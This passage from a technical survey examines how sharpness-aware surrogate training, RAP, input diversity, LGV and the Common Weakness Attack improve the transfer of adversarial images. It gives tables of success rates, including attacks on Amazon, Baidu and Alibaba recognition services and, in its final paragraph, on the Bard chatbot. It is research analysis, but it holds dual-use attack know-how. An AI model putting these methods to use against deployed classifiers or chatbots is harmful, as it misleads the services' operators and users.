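Unlike SAM training, this uses only the signs of the gradient, which suits a budget that limits each pixel value separately. It also takes the second step from the weakened image, whereas SAM first returns to the original weights. With a budget of 16/255, the backward step is about 1.1 units and the forward step 3.2. Before momentum and clipping, a pixel value whose gradient keeps its sign moves 2.1 units, while one whose gradient flips moves 4.3 units in the new direction.

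The full method adds a procedure that favors images on which the models' gradients agree. Chen and colleagues derive both parts from an approximation. For each possible classifier $i$, let $p_i$ be the nearest image at which the attack is locally as strong as possible, and let $H_i$ be the Hessian there with respect to the image. The attack at $x$ falls short of that optimum by about half of $(x-p_i)^\top H_i(x-p_i)$, where the loss has the sign that the attacker minimizes. On average over classifiers,

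$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x-p_i)^\top H_i(x-p_i)\big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\big[\|H_i\|_F\big]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\|x-p_i\|_2^2\big].$$

The shortfall is small if the loss is flat near these optima and $x$ lies close to all of them. This quantifies the earlier misalignment argument, with images in place of weights. The inequality assumes that a model's sharpness and its distance from $x$ are uncorrelated, which Chen and colleagues justify only by intuition. The average also includes unseen targets, whose curvature the attacker can't measure. Flattening the surrogates' loss around the image helps only if the target's loss also becomes flatter there.

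In their main test, Chen and colleagues attacked 31 unseen models at 16/255, using four ordinary ResNets and two adversarially trained networks as surrogates. Against a network protected by the HGD defense, the success rate was 76.2% with momentum alone, 79.0% with RAP, 87.9% with the SAM-like step and 95.6% with the full method. The SAM-like step helped whether or not any surrogate resembled the target. The gradient-agreement procedure helped most when one did, raising the success rate against the transformer ViT-B/16 by nearly 30 points. The full method takes twice as much computation per step as momentum alone, but it still did better with half as many steps.

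None of these six surrogates was trained with SAM, so the test doesn't show how much the image step would add to large-radius SAM. Zhang and colleagues aim for smoothness and similar gradients when training surrogates, and they see the Common Weakness Attack as pursuing the same two goals when optimizing the image.

### Nine techniques on two surrogates

Gubri and colleagues ran each technique on two ResNet-50 surrogates, one with standard training and one trained with large-radius SAM. Each cell lists the rate for the standard surrogate first.

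| Technique | What it adds to the attack | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (BIM) | | 7.3 → 25.2 | 17.8 → 48.8 | 35.4 → 69.0 |
| Ghost networks (GN) | random changes to the surrogate's skip connections | 12.9 → 28.8 | 27.8 → 52.8 | 46.5 → 71.0 |
| Skip gradient method (SGM) | more weight on gradients that pass through skip connections | 11.7 → 24.3 | 29.3 → 51.5 | 55.6 → 76.2 |
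| Large geometric vicinity (LGV) | many sets of weights from extra training at a high learning rate | 24.8 → 25.2 | 53.5 → 54.7 | 72.1 → 73.7 |
| Input diversity (DI) | random resizing of the image | 22.1 → 42.0 | 47.0 → 72.5 | 69.4 → 86.9 |
| Scale invariance (SI) | gradients from five rescaled copies of the image | 10.8 → 28.8 | 26.9 → 56.7 | 49.9 → 77.2 |
| Variance tuning (VT) | smoothing of the gradient over nearby images | 10.5 → 31.9 | 24.9 → 59.4 | 43.0 → 78.5 |
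| Momentum (MI) | a running sum of earlier gradients | 12.3 → 32.0 | 26.8 → 59.6 | 46.3 → 78.3 |
| Nesterov momentum (NI) | momentum with the gradient taken a step ahead | 8.3 → 20.6 | 22.3 → 46.5 | 43.9 → 70.5 |
| RAP | the search for a flat region around the image | 11.5 → 30.1 | 26.2 → 56.2 | 42.8 → 74.7 |

*Average transfer rates in percent over ten ImageNet targets, from Gubri and colleagues.*

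At a budget of 4/255, the large-radius surrogate adds 22 to 35 points to every technique except LGV, compared with 31 points for BIM alone. Changing the surrogate also helps more than changing the attack. BIM on the large-radius surrogate beats eight of the nine techniques on the standard surrogate at this budget, and all nine at 2/255.

Input diversity works best with large-radius SAM. Together they reach a 72.5% success rate at a perturbation budget of 4/255, more than input diversity achieves on the standard surrogate with twice the budget. The combination also helps against targets that are hard to fool from a ResNet-50, raising the success rate from 30.7% to 64.2% on Inception v3 and from 5.7% to 14.2% on the transformer ViT-B. The ViT-B figure is still below the 17.4% that slight adversarial training reached with BIM alone. Gubri and colleagues did not run the nine techniques on a surrogate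 with slight adversarial training, so the best pairing against transformers is unknown.

A technique that helps one surrogate may not help another. Nesterov momentum helps the standard surrogate at both 4/255 and 2/255, but it lowers the large-radius surrogate's success rate from 48.8% to 46.5% at 4/255 and from 25.2% to 20.6% at 2/255.

Gubri and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of flatness, from SAM and from RAP, are complementary. In their view, SAM finds more generic features, while RAP keeps the image from overfitting to a single model. RAP adds 8.4 points to BIM on the standard surrogate at 4/255 and 7.4 on the large-radius one. These similar gains fit their conclusion, since RAP should have added much less on the large-radius surrogate if SAM training had already placed the images on broad plateaus.

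However, ordinary momentum combines with SAM at least as well. It reaches 59.6% at 4/255, compared with 56.2% for RAP, and uses about a fifth as many gradients. Methods that don't seek flatness around the image can therefore also combine well with SAM.

Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-10 with a much smaller SAM radius. In targeted attacks on DenseNet-121 at 8/255, momentum and input diversity together raised the standard surrogate's success rate from 70.8% to 87.5%. The SAM surrogate reached 93.4% without either technique and 96.8% with both.

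Transformer surrogates gave less consistent results. A standard ViT-B/16 reached 75.3% against DenseNet-121 at 16/255 with momentum and input diversity, and its SAM-trained counterpart reached 95.6%. For ViT-B/32, which divides the image into larger patches, the rates were 66.4% and 78.1%. Against another convolutional target, the two versions of ViT-B/32 were nearly equal, at 48.4% and 48.9%. The surrogates are the same public models as before, which differ in more than the optimizer.

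### Why SAM adds so little to LGV

The LGV-SWA surrogate described earlier averages the weights that LGV's extra training collects, whereas LGV uses all the collected models in the attack. Without using SAM, LGV reaches a success rate of 53.5% at 4/255 from the standard ImageNet surrogate, which is higher than the rate of BIM on a large-radius surrogate. Starting LGV from the large-radius surrogate adds only 1.2 points.

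That small average combines decreases against some targets with increases against others. At 4/255, starting from SAM lowers the rate from 93.3% to 88.7% against ResNet-50 and from 78.1% to 74.3% against ResNet-152, but raises it from 64.4% to 70.3% against VGG19 and from 49.3% to 56.8% against Inception v1. With the other eight techniques, the large-radius surrogate did at least as well as the standard one against every target. Gubri and colleagues suspect a conflict between the two optimizers, since LGV continues with SGD from a point that SAM found.

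The further-training experiment by Zhang and colleagues in the previous section supports this, since their SAM surrogate got worse when they collected the extra weights with SGD and better when they used SAM. Their targeted results on DenseNet-121 also show what collecting with SGD does to a standard surrogate:

| Original training | Single model | Weights collected with SGD | Weights collected with SAM | Weights collected with SAM and Jacobian regularization |
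|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 36.4% | 53.4% | 65.7% | 68.1% |
| SAM | 55.8% | 51.3% | 63.4% | 65.6% |
| SAM and Jacobian regularization | 64.5% | 60.2% | 67.6% | 70.0% |

*Targeted transfer rates at 4/255 against DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-10, from Zhang and colleagues.*

Collecting weights with SGD improves the standard surrogate by 17 points and worsens the SAM surrogate by 4.5, making the two almost level. Their LGV results on ImageNet are also nearly equal. The SAM surrogate therefore seems to keep its advantage only while its weights stay near the SAM solution, which fits the idea that SGD moves them out of SAM's basin.

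The optimizer used while collecting the weights seems to matter more than the starting point, though. When SAM is used during collection, the model that started from standard training does slightly better than the one trained with SAM from the beginning.

The basin explanation fits the ImageNet results less well, because collecting weights with SGD from the large-radius surrogate raised its average transfer rate from 48.8% to 54.7% at 4/255 and left it at 25.2% at 2/255. At the smaller budget, the rate fell against all four residual targets but rose against VGG19, DenseNet-201 and both Inceptions. Perhaps the surrogate lost some of SAM's benefit but the variety among the collected models made up for it, especially against architectures unlike its own. Repeating the experiment with SAM as the collecting optimizer would show how much of that benefit LGV loses on ImageNet.

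Each of these ensembles is built from a single trained model. Zhang and colleagues argue that choosing a good region of weight space matters more than covering a large one, because one good surrogate can beat many poor ones. In the table, a single model trained with SAM and Jacobian regularization reaches 64.5%, while the full ensemble collected by running SGD from a standard model reaches 53.4%.

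### When flatness around the image predicts transfer

RAP originally rested on the assumption that images in flat regions transfer better. Its developers later supplied a theory in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*. They treat the surrogates and the targets as two distributions of models and bound an image's expected failure against the targets by the sum of three quantities:

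- its failure rate against the surrogates that the attacker actually has
- the sharpness of those surrogates' loss around the image
- the discrepancy between the surrogate and target distributions, measured by how differently adversarial images affect them

The third quantity is necessary because standard generalization theory assumes that training and test cases come from the same distribution. An attacker who crafts images on a ResNet-50 to fool a vision transformer violates that assumption, even if both models learned from the same photographs. Flatness around the image therefore predicts transfer only when the surrogates are similar enough to the target. Most earlier attacks address only one or two of the three quantities.

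Gubri and colleagues' results for individual targets are consistent with this. At 4/255, RAP on the large-radius surrogate fooled another ResNet-50 86.0% of the time but ViT-B only 7.9%. Seeking flatness in both the weights and the image evidently doesn't make attacks transfer well between these architectures. The 2025 theory's remedy is to attack a more diverse set of surrogates, which directly reduces the discrepancy.

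The bound has no separate term for SAM training, which could help by making the loss flatter around the image or by making the surrogate more like the targets. Zhang and colleagues measured higher gradient similarity, which suggests that SAM at least partly makes the surrogate more like the targets. The bound is also on an average over a distribution of possible targets, so it gives no guarantee for any particular one.

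### Attacks on commercial services

Zhang and colleagues submitted adversarial images from their ImageNette surrogates to three commercial image-recognition services in 2023:

| Surrogate | Amazon, 8/255 | Amazon, 16/255 | Baidu, 8/255 | Baidu, 16/255 | Alibaba, 8/255 | Alibaba, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 9.4% | 13.4% | 30.0% | 53.8% | 18.6% | 52.2% |
| SAM | 10.2% | 16.4% | 37.2% | 59.2% | 36.2% | 68.2% |
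| Input-gradient penalty | 10.4% | 23.6% | 45.8% | 60.0% | 48.8% | 86.0% |
| SAM and input-gradient penalty | 11.0% | 28.4% | 54.2% | 63.8% | 55.8% | 93.4% |
| SAM and Jacobian regularization | 11.4% | 16.2% | 45.8% | 61.2% | 48.0% | 79.0% |

*Untargeted success rates, from Zhang and colleagues.*

SAM beat standard training on every service at both budgets, but its gain ranged from less than one point on Amazon's service to almost 18 on Alibaba's. Adding the input-gradient penalty gave the best result in five of the six columns. Targeted attacks on Alibaba's service at 16/255 succeeded 6.4% of the time with the standard surrogate, 9.8% with SAM and 18.0% with SAM and the input-gradient penalty. On Amazon's service, the standard surrogate scored higher in targeted attacks at 8/255 (23.0%) than in untargeted ones (9.4%). Forcing a chosen answer should be harder than forcing any wrong one, so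 the two tests probably used different criteria for success.

Chen and colleagues attacked Google's chatbot Bard with 100 altered images, using three image encoders as surrogates. At 32/255, adding the Common Weakness Attack to an existing attack raised the share of images that Bard misdescribed from 20% to 28%. With so few images, chance could account for much of that difference.
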